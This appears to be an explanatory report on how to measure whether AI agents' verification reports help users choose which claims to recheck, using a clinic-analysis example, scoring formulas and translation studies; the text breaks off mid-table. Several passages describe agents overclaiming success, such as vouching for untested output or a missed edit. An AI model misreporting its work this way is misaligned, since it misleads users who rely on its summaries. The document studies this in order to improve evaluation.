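# Measuring whether AI verification reports help users decide what to recheck

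## What an AI verification report says and what a reader does with it

An AI agent is a system, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps on its own. It opens files, runs commands, searches and writes code, then delivers finished work such as a program, a spreadsheet or a written analysis, along with a message describing what it did. A verification report is the part of that message that covers what the agent checked, what it did not check and how sure it is. Some reports are a page long, but many are a single line, such as "All done, tests pass".

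The person who receives the work can accept it as it stands or redo all of it, which defeats the purpose of handing it over. Often it is more sensible to recheck a few things. A verification report helps her decide what to recheck if it leads her to the parts that are wrong, which even an honest and careful report may not do.

### Twenty claims, three errors and five checks

Suppose the manager of a group of clinics asks an agent why patients have missed more appointments this year. The agent goes through the booking records and returns a four-page analysis. It contains 20 claims that she could check against the records, such as how many appointments patients missed each quarter, which clinic has the worst rate, and when the clinics began sending text reminders. Three of the claims are wrong, but she doesn't know how many or which ones. To check a claim, she has to work it out again from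 the records, and she has time to check five before a meeting.

Now keep the analysis exactly as it is, errors included, and vary only the message that comes with it. The agent might write:

> The analysis is complete. I verified all 20 findings against the booking records, and everything checks out.

Or it might write:

> The analysis is complete. Please note that any of these findings may contain errors, so review them carefully before you rely on them.

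Or this:

> The analysis is complete. I recomputed 16 of the 20 findings from the booking records. I could not confirm the other four: the rate of missed appointments at the Northside clinic, where some rows look like duplicates; the month in which text reminders began, which I inferred from a file name; the rate among new patients, because the records do not define "new"; and the cost of a missed appointment, which comes from an old memo.

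The "all verified" message gives the manager no reason to open the records, though she may still look up a figure that seems odd. "Anything may be wrong" gives her a reason to check but doesn't indicate where to start. If the message names four claims, she can use four of her five checks on those and the fifth on another claim she suspects. How much this helps depends on how many of the three errors are among the four named claims, and the wording doesn't guarantee that any are. An agent can fail to confirm a correct figure, and it can recompute a wrong figure and get the same wrong answer.

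The example simplifies by treating all claims as equally important and equally quick to check. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) study which AI answers people should review first when they cannot review all of them. They point out that errors also differ in how much harm they do, how easily a reviewer can repair them and how much effort the review takes. A mildly suspicious claim that a single lookup would correct may deserve a check more than a very suspicious one that the records cannot settle.

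### What the agent writes, and why people read it

A verification report makes claims about actions ("I recomputed 16 of the 20 findings"), evidence ("from the booking records"), completion ("the analysis is complete") and confidence ("everything checks out"), often in the same sentence. Problems tend to arise when one kind of claim is used to support another. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that tested a rebuilt plugin with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The plugin initialised in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. The agent had run the test and reported the result correctly, but the test didn't show that the plugin would start in the real program. They say a faithful report would give the test result,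 name the mock client, and add that startup in the real program still had to be checked.

Companies that make agents give similar advice. In the starter prompt of its *Codex Prompting Guide*, OpenAI instructs its coding models to mark every plan item as done, blocked or cancelled before finishing, and to suggest ways to verify whatever they could not do themselves. Anthropic advises users of its coding agent, Claude Code, to have it show evidence such as test output instead of asserting success.

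All this matters more because people mostly don't seem to watch agents at work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers rarely monitored an agent live, and when they reviewed its work afterwards they relied on plans, test results and summaries of changes. People hand a task to an agent so that they can do something else in the meantime, and the full log of its steps is long and tedious. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma: a log detailed enough to expose an error is too long to read, while a summary of the process can hide the error.

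Software design pushes readers the same way. *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's guide for developers, includes a prompt that tells the model to treat its final answer as the user's "first look" at the work, because the interface collapses the earlier progress messages once the answer appears. So the final message is often the only account anyone reads before accepting the work. But more than a third of the coding reports that Yang and colleagues sampled contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

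### Flags, blanket caveats and overclaims

A flag is a hedge or mark attached to one identifiable claim, passage or step. The clinic manager's four-claim message contains four flags. A flag can be a sentence, a coloured highlight or a low score beside a figure.

A blanket caveat is a warning that applies equally to everything in the output, such as "Any of these findings may contain errors." A detailed paragraph about the limits of booking data is still a blanket caveat if it applies equally to all 20 claims. If the agent wrote "could not confirm" beside each of the 20 claims, that would be a blanket caveat too, because it wouldn't help the manager decide where to look.

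An overclaim is a statement of success or verification that the agent's own records (the log of commands, files and results) do not support. For example, an agent overclaims if it recomputes 16 of 20 findings and writes that it verified all 20. Errors in the work are not enough to make a report an overclaim. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, applies the same rule to the builders' final reports. It counts a contradiction in the builder's own records against a report about earlier testing, but not a later failure on new test cases. In one such contradiction, an agent vouched for the output of its final program, although the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

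*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for a related problem, in which an agent asserts completion when the state of the environment it worked in shows otherwise. This can happen without overclaiming. Suppose the clinic agent really did recompute all 20 findings, but from a table in which the Northside rows appear twice. The Northside figure is wrong, yet "I recomputed all 20 findings" is true and the records confirm it. The manager is no better off than with an overclaiming agent, but the remedy is better checks rather than a more honest description of them.

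### How much to check and what to check

The manager's five checks are her review budget, which is the number of checks or amount of time a reviewer can spend on one piece of work. Review budgets are tight and likely to get tighter, because human capacity for review does not grow when agents produce more (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026). Anything outside the budget goes out unreviewed, so if one of the 15 claims the manager doesn't check is wrong, she takes the error into the meeting.

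A verification report can change how much she checks (volume) or which items she checks (allocation). Suppose that with no message she would have checked the first two claims on the page. The blanket caveat worries her, so she uses all five checks on the first five claims. Her volume has more than doubled, but she is still reading from the top, and if she catches an error she would have missed, it is because she checked more claims. Suppose instead that she receives the message with four flags and still makes only two checks, but makes them on the Northside rate and the start of the text reminders. She has then changed her allocation while keeping the same volume.

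A warning that moves someone from no checks to five will catch some errors, and for a careless reader that may matter most. But someone who had never seen the analysis could have written that warning. To learn whether the agent's hedges indicate where the errors are, an evaluator has to measure whether readers shift their checks towards the claims that are wrong. An evaluator who only counts checks would record the blanket caveat as a success and the four flags as a failure.

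Neither an "all verified" message nor a blanket caveat helps a reader who can recheck only a limited number of claims decide which ones to check. The first message removes the reason to check at all. The caveat gives a reason to check but no guidance on where, because it casts the same doubt on the 17 sound claims as on the three bad ones. A reader who sees the same warning on every piece of work might also stop reading warnings.

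Over-hedging is also a serious failure, because if an evaluation penalises only false statements, an agent can pass it by reporting nothing. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported adding a tooltip, a short pop-up explanation, in seven places on a website when it had missed one of them. A good correction keeps the claim about the other six and flags the missing one. Withdrawing the whole statement also removes the falsehood, but the user loses a true account of what the agent did. Yang and colleagues therefore propose that evaluators hold the work fixed and compare an overstated report, a faithful one and an over-hedged one. All three should then get the same score for the task but different scores for reporting.

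### Accurate reports that do not help

A report can therefore be accurate without being useful. In the clinic example, the blanket caveat that the analysis may contain errors is accurate, since the analysis contains three, but it doesn't help a reader decide what to recheck.

Accurate statements about specific checks can be just as unhelpful. The agent that recomputed every figure from the table with duplicate rows described its checks correctly, but those checks could not have caught the Northside error. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) reports the same problem in coding agents, where correctly reported facts did not always lead to the right verdict. A true report that all tests pass may also leave the user with more to review. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) argues that when an agent writes both the code and the tests,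 the tests are no longer independent evidence, and the user has to check whether they capture what she wanted.

A report's flags can be accurate and still direct the reader to the wrong claims. Suppose the four claims the agent flagged as unconfirmed are all correct, and the three errors are among the 16 it recomputed. The report accurately describes what the agent could and could not confirm, but the manager who follows the flags spends four of her five checks on correct figures. She would find more errors, on average, by picking five claims at random.

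An inaccurate report can still be good enough. One of the reports that Yang and colleagues examined gave a wrong count in a comparison of directories, but the comparison was still usable. If the clinic agent had written that it recomputed 15 findings when it had recomputed 16, but had still flagged the right claims, the manager would have lost nothing.

A report's usefulness can't be judged from its text alone, because it also depends on what the reader would have done without the report. A manager who already distrusts the Northside data gains little from a flag on the Northside rate. Wang and colleagues account for the reader by defining the verifiability of an agent's output as the expected agreement between the user's judgment of it and the truth. This is the right kind of measure, but it leaves out the effort of checking. Someone who rechecks all 20 claims will also judge them correctly,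 even though the report saved her no work. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns AI in regulated firms, focuses on this effort. It argues that buyers should ask vendors less about a tool's accuracy and more about whether it can detect its own errors, since that determines how much people have to review.

It would be easier to ask readers whether they found the report helpful, or how much they trust the agent, but they would answer before they knew what they had missed. The manager may well rate the "all verified" message highly because it was clear and friendly and saved her an afternoon, and she may not learn about the Northside figure for months. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried a new interface for reviewing an agent's work, people became more confident in their decisions without becoming meaningfully more accurate.

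Trust ratings are also hard to interpret because neither a higher nor a lower score is clearly better. The manager should trust 17 of the claims and distrust three. A single score for the agent averages over all 20, so it can rise or fall without her getting any better at telling the two groups apart. Ratings do show whether people like receiving a certain kind of message, which a company has reason to care about. Measuring whether the message helped the manager requires recording which claims she opened and comparing them with the three that were wrong.

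## How to score a report by the checking it causes

An evaluator who knows which claims the manager opened, and which three were wrong, still needs a standard for which claims she should have opened. Decision theory sets that standard by comparing the effort a check takes with the loss it prevents on average. She may therefore have been right to open a sound claim, since she could not know it was sound, or to skip a wrong one, if an error there was unlikely or would have done little harm.

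### When a check is worth making

Take one claim, and let p be the probability that it is wrong, given everything the reader knows, including the report. Let L be the loss if she misses an error in it, c the cost of checking it, and d the chance that a check finds an error that is there. If she skips the check, she expects to lose p × L. If she checks, she pays c and still expects to lose (1 − d) × p × L, because the check may miss the error. Checking pays when c + (1 − d) × p × L is smaller than p × L, which simplifies to:

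d × p × L > c

A claim is worth checking when its probability of error exceeds c / (d × L), where c is the effort of a check, d is the probability that a check catches an error, and L is the harm from a missed error, measured in the same units as c. If a missed error is 5 times as bad as the effort of a check, and checks catch every error, the cut-off is 20%. If it is 10 times as bad, the cut-off is 10%.

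*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses a similar rule for security analysts deciding which alerts to investigate. It weights a missed attack at 10 and a false alarm at 1, which gives a cut-off of 1/11, or about 9%. This is slightly below 10% because the paper's rule counts only investigations that find nothing, whereas the manager's rule counts every check.

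A report can bear on any of the four quantities. When the agent writes that the records do not define "new" patients, the manager has reason to suspect the rate among new patients, but also reason to think that d is low, since she may not be able to settle the question from the records however long she looks. If she repeats a calculation from the table with the duplicate rows, d is zero for the error those rows cause. L and c account for the differences in harm and review effort that Park and colleagues emphasise.

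Often more claims pass the test than the reader has time to check. She should then start with the claims that have the highest d × p × L / c. If d, L and c are the same for every claim, as in the clinic example, these are the claims most likely to be wrong.

### Why a blanket caveat cannot reorder the claims

Bayes's rule gives the effect of a report on p. Its simplest form uses odds:

odds of error after the report = odds of error before × likelihood ratio

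A mark's likelihood ratio is the probability that a wrong claim would carry it, divided by the probability that a sound claim would. Suppose the agent's four flags fall on two of the three wrong claims and two of the 17 sound ones. The likelihood ratio of a flag is then (2/3) / (2/17), so a flag multiplies the odds that a claim is wrong by about 5.7. The absence of a flag multiplies those odds by (1/3) / (15/17), or about 0.38.

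A blanket caveat applies to every claim, wrong or sound, so both probabilities are 1 and so is their ratio. Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so the manager has no reason to reorder the claims after reading the caveat, however strongly it is worded.

The caveat can still change her estimate of how many errors the analysis contains. If she had assumed that agents get 5% of claims wrong and now thinks 15% is more realistic, more claims may pass the checking rule, and she will check more of them. This benefit depends on her having been too optimistic.

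The caveat could help if an agent attached it only to its weaker analyses. A manager with ten analyses could then use it to decide which one to open, but it still wouldn't help her choose among the 20 claims inside. If an agent attaches the caveat to every analysis, the caveat doesn't help with either decision.

### The clinic example in numbers

Two of the same four flags are right, and the third error is among the 16 unflagged claims. Assuming that checking a wrong claim always reveals the error, the manager finds 5 × 3/20 = 0.75 errors on average if she checks five claims at random. If she checks the four flagged claims and one unflagged claim picked at random, she finds an average of 2 + 1/16, or about 2.06.

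To see whether the checking was worth it, we can remove the limit of five and let her check as many claims as the rule recommends. The table gives the number of checks plus the losses from missed errors, with c = 1.

| Situation | No warning | Blanket caveat | Four flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed error costs 5, and the reader knows that 15% of claims are wrong | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| A missed error costs 10, and the reader at first believes that 5% are wrong | 30 | 20 | 14 |

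When a missed error adds 5 to her loss and each check adds 1, checking a typical claim prevents an average loss of only 0.15 × 5 = 0.75. So she checks nothing, with or without the caveat, and the three missed errors bring her loss to 15. The flags split the claims into four with a 50% chance of error and 16 with a chance of about 6%. She checks only the four flagged claims and misses one error, so her loss is 4 + 5 = 9.

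When each missed error adds 10 to the loss, a reader who believes 5% of the claims are wrong again checks nothing, but this is now a mistake and she loses 30. If the caveat raises her estimate to the true rate of 15%, each check prevents an average loss of 1.5 and adds only 1, so she checks all 20 claims and loses 20. With flags, she checks four claims, misses one error and loses 14. She would check the same four claims even if she still believed the error rate was 5%, because a flag raises her estimate for a claim to about 23%, well above the 10% cut-off, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 2%.

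The caveat's reduction of 10 in the second row assumes that the manager has time to check everything. If she can make only five checks, the caveat lowers her total from 30 to just 27.5, while the flags still lower it to 14.

The caveat's saving also comes entirely from correcting a mistaken belief about the error rate. A reader who knew the true rate would have checked all 20 claims without any warning, for a loss of 20. The caveat would not reduce her loss, but the flags would reduce it by 6. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal as the amount by which it could reduce expected loss if someone used it optimally, and argues that when an AI assists a person, what matters is the value of the AI's signal and the person's own information together. A flag on a figure that the manager already distrusts therefore adds little.

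### Scoring the flags

Most of the scores evaluators need are simple counts. The table applies them to the clinic example with five checks, comparing a manager who checks the flagged claims first with one who picks claims at random.

| Score | Definition | Flags first | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag precision | flagged errors / flagged claims | 2/4 = 50% | n/a |
| Flag recall | flagged errors / all errors | 2/3 = 67% | n/a |
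| Lift | share wrong among flagged claims / share wrong among unflagged claims | 50% / 6.25% = 8 | n/a |
| Errors found at a fixed budget | errors the reader finds in k checks (here k = 5) | 2.06 | 0.75 |
| Wasted checks | checks on sound claims | 2.94 | 4.25 |
| Errors missed in unflagged material | unflagged errors that the reader does not find | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Time to first error | checks, or minutes, until the reader finds an error | 1.67 checks | 5.25 checks |
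| False rejection | sound claims the reader rejects / all sound claims | depends on the reader | depends on the reader |

The figure of 5.25 applies only if the random checker keeps going until she finds an error, even past her fifth check. If she stops at five, she has a 40% chance of finding no error.

Flags do worse than random checking on only one score, errors missed in unflagged material. A random checker has a one-in-four chance of finding the unflagged error, while a manager who follows the flags has one spare check for the 16 unflagged claims. So even helpful flags make errors in unflagged material easier to miss, and an evaluator who counts only the errors in flagged material will overlook this.

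None of these scores is reliable on its own. If an evaluator counts a blanket caveat as flagging all 20 claims, the caveat has 100% recall. Its precision is 15%, the same as the overall error rate, and its lift is undefined because there are no unflagged claims to compare with. An agent could get high precision by flagging only the claim it is most sure is wrong.

Also, no single level of precision is good enough everywhere. By the checking rule, a flag is worth following if its precision exceeds c / (d × L). When missing an error is five times as bad as spending the effort on a check, up to four wasted checks for every error found are acceptable. A wasted check takes effort, but it is not evidence that the reader chose badly.

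All of this requires an answer key. When there isn't one, researchers sometimes use human corrections in place of known errors. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), a study of professional translators who edit machine translations, calculates precision, recall and lift this way. Its lift is the probability of an edit inside highlighted text divided by the probability of an edit outside it. It also reports the reverse ratio, the probability that edited text is highlighted divided by the probability that unedited text is. With errors in place of edits, that is the likelihood ratio, which was 5.7 in the clinic example. But a highlight can itself prompt an edit, so high scores may partly reflect editors following the highlights. The study therefore also compares the highlights with edits by people who had not seen them.

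### Scoring the reader

Good flags achieve nothing if the reader ignores them. Researchers who study alarms use a pair of terms for how people respond. Compliance means acting when a warning appears, and reliance means refraining from action when no warning appears. For a verification report:

compliance = flagged claims checked / flagged claims

reliance = unflagged claims left alone / unflagged claims

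The manager who checks the four flagged claims and one other has a compliance of 100% and a reliance of 94%. Neither figure is good or bad in itself, since the report may have flagged the wrong claims. Research on AI advice uses "reliance" differently, usually to mean following the AI's recommendation.

Compliance and reliance compare the reader's checks with the flags. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed for tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen, compares them with the truth. Let the hit rate be the share of wrong claims that the reader checks and the false-alarm rate the share of sound claims that she checks. Let z convert a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. Then:

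sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

response threshold = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Sensitivity measures how well the reader's checks separate wrong claims from sound ones, and the response threshold measures how reluctant she is to check at all. Suppose a blanket caveat leads a reader to check ten random claims instead of five. On average, her hit rate and false-alarm rate both rise from 25% to 50%. The extra checking lowers her threshold from 0.67 to 0 but leaves her sensitivity at zero. A reader who checks only the four flagged claims has a hit rate of 67% and a false-alarm rate of 12%, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.6.

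With only three errors per analysis, hit rates of exactly 0% or 100% are common, and z is infinite at those rates. An evaluator has to pool results from many readers or many pieces of work before these formulas give usable numbers.

False rejection is hard to define because most research on AI advice studies a different situation. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 experiments that measured whether people rely on AI when they should. They define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and they find that researchers have not agreed on how to measure either. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses one common approach, which is to record the user's own answer before the AI gives advice. If the user's answer was wrong and the AI's was right, but the user keeps her own, the researchers record "incorrect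 self-reliance".

This doesn't carry over well to finished work. The manager asked the agent because she didn't know the answers, so she has no prior answer for each of the 20 claims. It is simpler to count the sound claims that she deletes, rewrites or refuses to use. If she drops the two flagged claims that are sound without checking them, she falsely rejects two of the 17 sound claims, or 12%. If she checks them and keeps them, she wastes two checks but doesn't falsely reject any claims.

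### Calibration is not enough

An agent can also give each claim a probability of being correct. The usual test of these probabilities is calibration, which measures how closely they match observed frequencies. If the agent is well calibrated, about 85% of the claims it calls 85% likely to be correct are correct.

In the clinic analysis, 17 of the 20 claims (85%) are correct. An agent that writes "85% likely correct" beside every claim is therefore perfectly calibrated, but the manager can't tell from these labels which claims to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) make the same point in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* about a model that always states 70% and is right 70% of the time.

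The standard measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator groups claims by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The constant 85% has an ECE of zero. The manager needs discrimination, which means higher confidence for right claims than for wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. Ties earn half credit, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) notes, so a constant score gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

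An agent that gives the four flagged claims 50% and the other 16 about 94% is also perfectly calibrated, because half of the flagged claims and 15 of the other 16 are correct. But its AUROC is 0.77. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), reflects both calibration and discrimination. Lower is better, and the score falls from 0.128 for the constant 85% to 0.097 for the agent that uses 50% and 94%.

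Calibration can improve without any improvement in discrimination. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to convert a model's raw confidence scores into realistic probabilities. In one test on trivia questions, this cut the ECE of the model's stated confidence from 39.54 to 2.17 percentage points, while the AUROC stayed at 0.648. In other tests the conversion did improve discrimination, most of all where the raw scores had tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

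They also prove a limit on what any score can do. If q is the share of answers that are correct and I is the mutual information between score and correctness (roughly, how much the score reveals about whether an answer is right), then:

|AUROC − ½| ≤ √( I / (2q(1 − q)) )

If the score contains no information about correctness, I is zero and the ranking can be no better than chance. Rescaling the score cannot add that information.

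*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes how some methods calibrated an overconfident model by lowering its confidence on every question alike, as a blanket caveat would. That brought average confidence close to average accuracy, so ECE looked good, but AUROC remained poor.

A calibrated model may flag none of its errors. By the definition Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use, a model that is right 90% of the time is calibrated if it states 90% confidence in every answer. Yet they argue that calibration is more useful than AUROC once people are using a system. They imagine two models that are both right 90% of the time, and prefer the calibrated one because its errors "are flagged rather than looking identical to its 90% correct answers". Flagging errors this way requires discrimination, which is what AUROC measures.

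Calibration does, however, affect how many claims a user checks. Suppose an agent gives each flagged claim a 98% chance of being correct and each of the others 99.9%. A manager who has already decided to make five checks can start with the lowest numbers and do exactly as well as before. But a manager who uses the numbers to decide whether to check at all, with a cut-off of a 20% chance of error, will check nothing because even the flagged claims have only a 2% chance.

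### Risk-coverage curves

Precision and recall describe flags at a single cut-off, but graded scores let the reader choose how much to check. A risk-coverage curve shows the result of each choice. The evaluator ranks the claims by confidence and assumes the reader accepts those ranked above a cut-off without checking them. Coverage is the share of all claims the reader accepts, and risk is the share of accepted claims that are wrong.

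In the clinic example, if the manager accepts everything, coverage is 100% and risk is 15%. If she accepts only the unflagged claims, coverage is 80% and risk drops to 6.25%. With the constant 85%, she has no basis for choosing which claims to accept, so the expected risk is 15% at every level of coverage and the curve is flat.

*BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026) uses such a curve to decide how much people should review when AI agents extract facts about battery experiments from web pages and papers. The system accepts high-confidence facts and sends the rest to an expert. The paper calculates the remaining errors as risk × coverage and treats the expert's effort as proportional to 1 − coverage. In the clinic example, errors remain in 6.25% × 80% = 5% of claims, or one in 20, and the effort is four checks. The paper also sets a stricter threshold for important facts, such as a battery's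 chemistry, in line with the checking rule when L is high.

Their calculation assumes that the expert, here the manager, checks every item the system sends her and is always right. If she recognises only 80% of the errors she checks, she misses an average of 0.4 errors among the two flagged, so 1.4 errors remain instead of one.

Some researchers reduce the curve to a single number, the area under it, where lower is better. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) reports both this area and ECE. Recalibrating the assistant's confidence scores cut ECE by about half, from 0.325 to 0.164, but lowered the area only from 0.079 to 0.076. The paper presents both changes as improvements, but recalibration made almost no difference for someone deciding what to recheck.

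### Budgets in software defect prediction

Software engineers had to choose what to check in limited time well before AI agents existed. Defect prediction tries to identify program changes that are likely to contain bugs, so that developers can review those first. Reviewing a large change takes longer than reviewing a small one, so researchers developed "effort-aware" scores, which usually measure effort in lines of code.

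The best-known measure is recall at 20% of effort, the share of defective changes that developers would find if they read 20% of all changed lines in the model's recommended order. The 20% comes from findings that about 80% of defects are in about 20% of files. *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* (2017) concedes that there is "nothing magical" about the figure and uses it to stay consistent with earlier work. For a manager who has time to check five of 20 claims, recall at 25% would be more suitable.

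Even with a fixed budget, a report can score higher on recall because it prompts more checks, rather than better-chosen ones. In *Revisiting supervised and unsupervised models for effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction*, Huang, Xia and Lo (2018) examined why a trivial method, which put changes to small files first, had surprisingly beaten a trained model at the same budget of 20% of the lines of code. In tests that kept the changes in chronological order, the trivial method found 43% of defective changes and the trained model found 31%. But small files tend to get small changes, so developers using the trivial method had to open 2.3 times as many changes to read the same number of lines. They also switched between tasks far more often and met more false alarms, so lines of code were a poor measure of the effort c.

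Huang and colleagues therefore add two scores. One is the share of all changes that developers must open within the budget. The other is initial false alarms, the number of defect-free changes developers inspect before the first defective one. Huang and colleagues chose the second score because earlier studies found that developers abandon a tool whose first few suggestions are wrong. Their formula for it also counts the first defective change, while *Improving vulnerability type prediction and line-level detection via adversarial training-based data augmentation* (2025) subtracts one to exclude that change.

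Huang and colleagues also built a model that first picks out the changes that are probably defective, then ranks them by their chance of a defect divided by their size. This ranking is the checking rule for a limited budget with d and L held constant. The new model improved allocation because it found 47% to 108% more defective changes than the earlier trained model, depending on the test, while developers opened a similar share of changes.

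Work on AI-generated code now uses these scores. *CoHalLo* (Jia, Sang and colleagues, 2025) ranks the lines of a generated program by how likely each is to be wrong. A reader following the ranking would read 5.73 correct lines on average before reaching the first wrong one. The top 1% of lines contains 5.3% of the wrong ones, about five times what she would find by reading at random. But to find 20% of the wrong lines, she would have to read 15.5% of the code, compared with about 20% at random. So the ranking is useful when she can check only a very small share of the code but helps little when she can check more, a difference that a single score would not show.

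In *Rethinking Effort Awareness*, Bludau and Pretschner argue that effort-aware evaluations ignore the role of time in software work and so overstate how well the methods perform. For example, in Huang and colleagues' time-ordered tests, the models ranked two months of changes at once, whereas developers usually review changes as they come in. The objection matters less for a verification report on a single piece of work, because all the claims arrive together. It applies fully to someone who receives reports all day and must decide how much time to spend on each.

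### Separating volume from allocation

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, provide the closest existing method for separating the two effects. They study people who receive a recommendation from an AI and decide whether to follow it or their own judgment. Their "reliance level" is the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They then compare the person's results with those of three ideal decision-makers:

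- one who must always follow the AI or always follow the human, whichever is better overall (the baseline)
- one who makes the best choice in each case (the benchmark)
- one who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but in the best possible cases

Reliance loss is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. It is the gap between the benchmark and the results of an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI as often as the real person does. Discrimination loss, the loss from following the AI in the wrong cases, is the gap between that ideal decision-maker's results and the real person's. Both losses are divided by the difference between the baseline and the benchmark.

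The same method applies to checking. With L = 5, a manager who must check everything or nothing does best to check nothing, and loses 15. One who makes the best use of the flags loses 9. Suppose the real manager receives the flags, ignores them and checks the first two claims on the page, which turn out to be sound. She loses 17, made up of 2 for the checks and 15 for the errors. If she had checked two flagged claims instead, she would on average have found one error and lost 12. Of the 8 she lost compared with the best use of the flags, 3 came from checking too few claims and 5 from checking the wrong ones.

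This split can change the conclusion drawn from an experiment. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help, and found that most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people follow the AI too readily. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this accounted for very little of the loss, so a warning to trust the AI less would have addressed the smaller problem.

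In their main estimates, Guo and colleagues let the ideal decision-maker learn from the same answers they use to score it. This makes it look too good and probably inflates the discrimination loss. They say their conclusions held when they used a more cautious estimate.

### Which scores need real readers

An evaluator can calculate flag precision, flag recall, lift, ECE and AUROC from a report and an answer key, without recruiting participants. These scores describe the information in the report, which limits how much the report can help. A report with a lift of 1, for example, cannot improve anyone's allocation of checking.

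Risk-coverage curves, recall at 20% of effort and initial false alarms are usually calculated for an imaginary reviewer, although they look more like measures of human work. This reviewer starts at the top of the ranking, never skips an item and recognises every error. Jia and colleagues' figure of 5.73 sound lines, for instance, comes from comparing a ranking with labelled code, and no reviewer read the lines in that order. The expected values in the clinic example are simulations of the same kind.

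When a study uses hypothetical readers, the assumptions about their behavior can determine the result. Chowdhury and Tanvir compare ways of showing confidence scores to hypothetical security analysts, and report that a badly designed display leads to many more missed attacks. They assumed that analysts who saw the bad display would investigate only alerts that scored 70% or more, and that those who saw the good one would follow the recommended cut-off of about 9%. Given those cut-offs, more missed attacks are almost inevitable with the bad display. The study shows what would happen if analysts behaved this way, but it didn't test whether they do.

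Compliance, reliance, false rejection, the signal detection scores and Guo and colleagues' two losses all require a record of what real people did. Errors found, wasted checks and time to first error also require one if they are to describe readers rather than an ideal checker. The record has to show which items each person opened and what they concluded about each one, because someone who followed good flags and someone who simply checked more can get the same final mark for the corrected work. It should also include people who saw the same work without the report, to show what readers would have opened anyway.

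## Experiments that mark doubtful passages and record what people check

*QE4PE*, the translation study by Sarti and colleagues, recorded how professionals edited machine translations with and without highlights, and which mistakes they corrected.

### Highlights for professional translators

The study involved 42 translators, half working from English into Italian and half from English into Dutch. For each language, three translators edited the texts in advance, 12 did the main task, and six graded the results. The main task used 51 machine-translated documents, a mix of social media posts and biomedical abstracts totaling about 6,800 words.

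The 24 translators in the main task worked in four conditions, with three people per condition in each language:

- **No highlights.**
- **Oracle highlights** marked passages that at least two of the three earlier translators had changed. Researchers use oracle flags, which draw on knowledge of where people found errors, as a best case.
- **Trained-model highlights** came from XCOMET, a model that had learned from errors people marked in other translations.
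- **Uncertainty highlights** marked words the translation model itself was unsure about. The researchers ran it ten times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and looked for words whose probability varied most.

The highlights were selective, covering between 12% and 20% of the text. A warm-up task measured each translator's speed, and each condition had one fast, one average and one slow translator per language.

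The researchers also planted the same 13 serious errors in the drafts in both languages. They swapped numbers, corrupted acronyms and, in one abstract, changed "no significant differences" to "significant differences".

### Telling good highlights from highlights that provoke edits

Translators who saw highlights were between 2 and 4.6 times as likely to edit highlighted text as other text. To find out how much of this came from the highlights prompting edits, Sarti and colleagues "projected" them onto the work of people who had not seen them:

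1. Take the edits of the translators who had no highlights.
2. Lay another group's highlights over those edits and calculate the lift. The highlights cannot have provoked these edits, because the translators never saw them.
3. Repeat this with random highlights that cover a similar share of the words, to find the lift that chance would produce.
4. Compare the projected lift with the lift among people who did see the highlights. The difference is an estimate of what displaying them did.

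The oracle highlights had a projected lift of 6.0 in Italian and 2.55 in Dutch. The lowest projected lift for any real highlights was 1.83, while random highlights reached 1.20 in Italian and 1.14 in Dutch. So all three kinds marked text that translators tended to change without prompting.

The random highlights are a better baseline than a lift of exactly 1. In Italian, their lift was 1.0 within each kind of text, but 1.20 when the texts were combined, because social media posts had both more highlights and more edits than the abstracts. Without the random control, the same effect would have made the real highlights look better than they were.

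Projection also lets researchers compare the same stretches of text with and without the highlights displayed. The table gives the share of text that translators edited. The figures for unhighlighted text are calculated from the precision and lift that the paper reports.

| Highlights | Highlighted text: hidden → shown | Other text: hidden → shown |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, oracle | 18% → 37% | 3% → 8% |
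| Italian, trained model | 14% → 28% | 4% → 14% |
| Italian, uncertainty | 11% → 25% | 4% → 11% |
| Dutch, oracle | 28% → 26% | 11% → 6% |
| Dutch, trained model | 28% → 24% | 12% → 7% |
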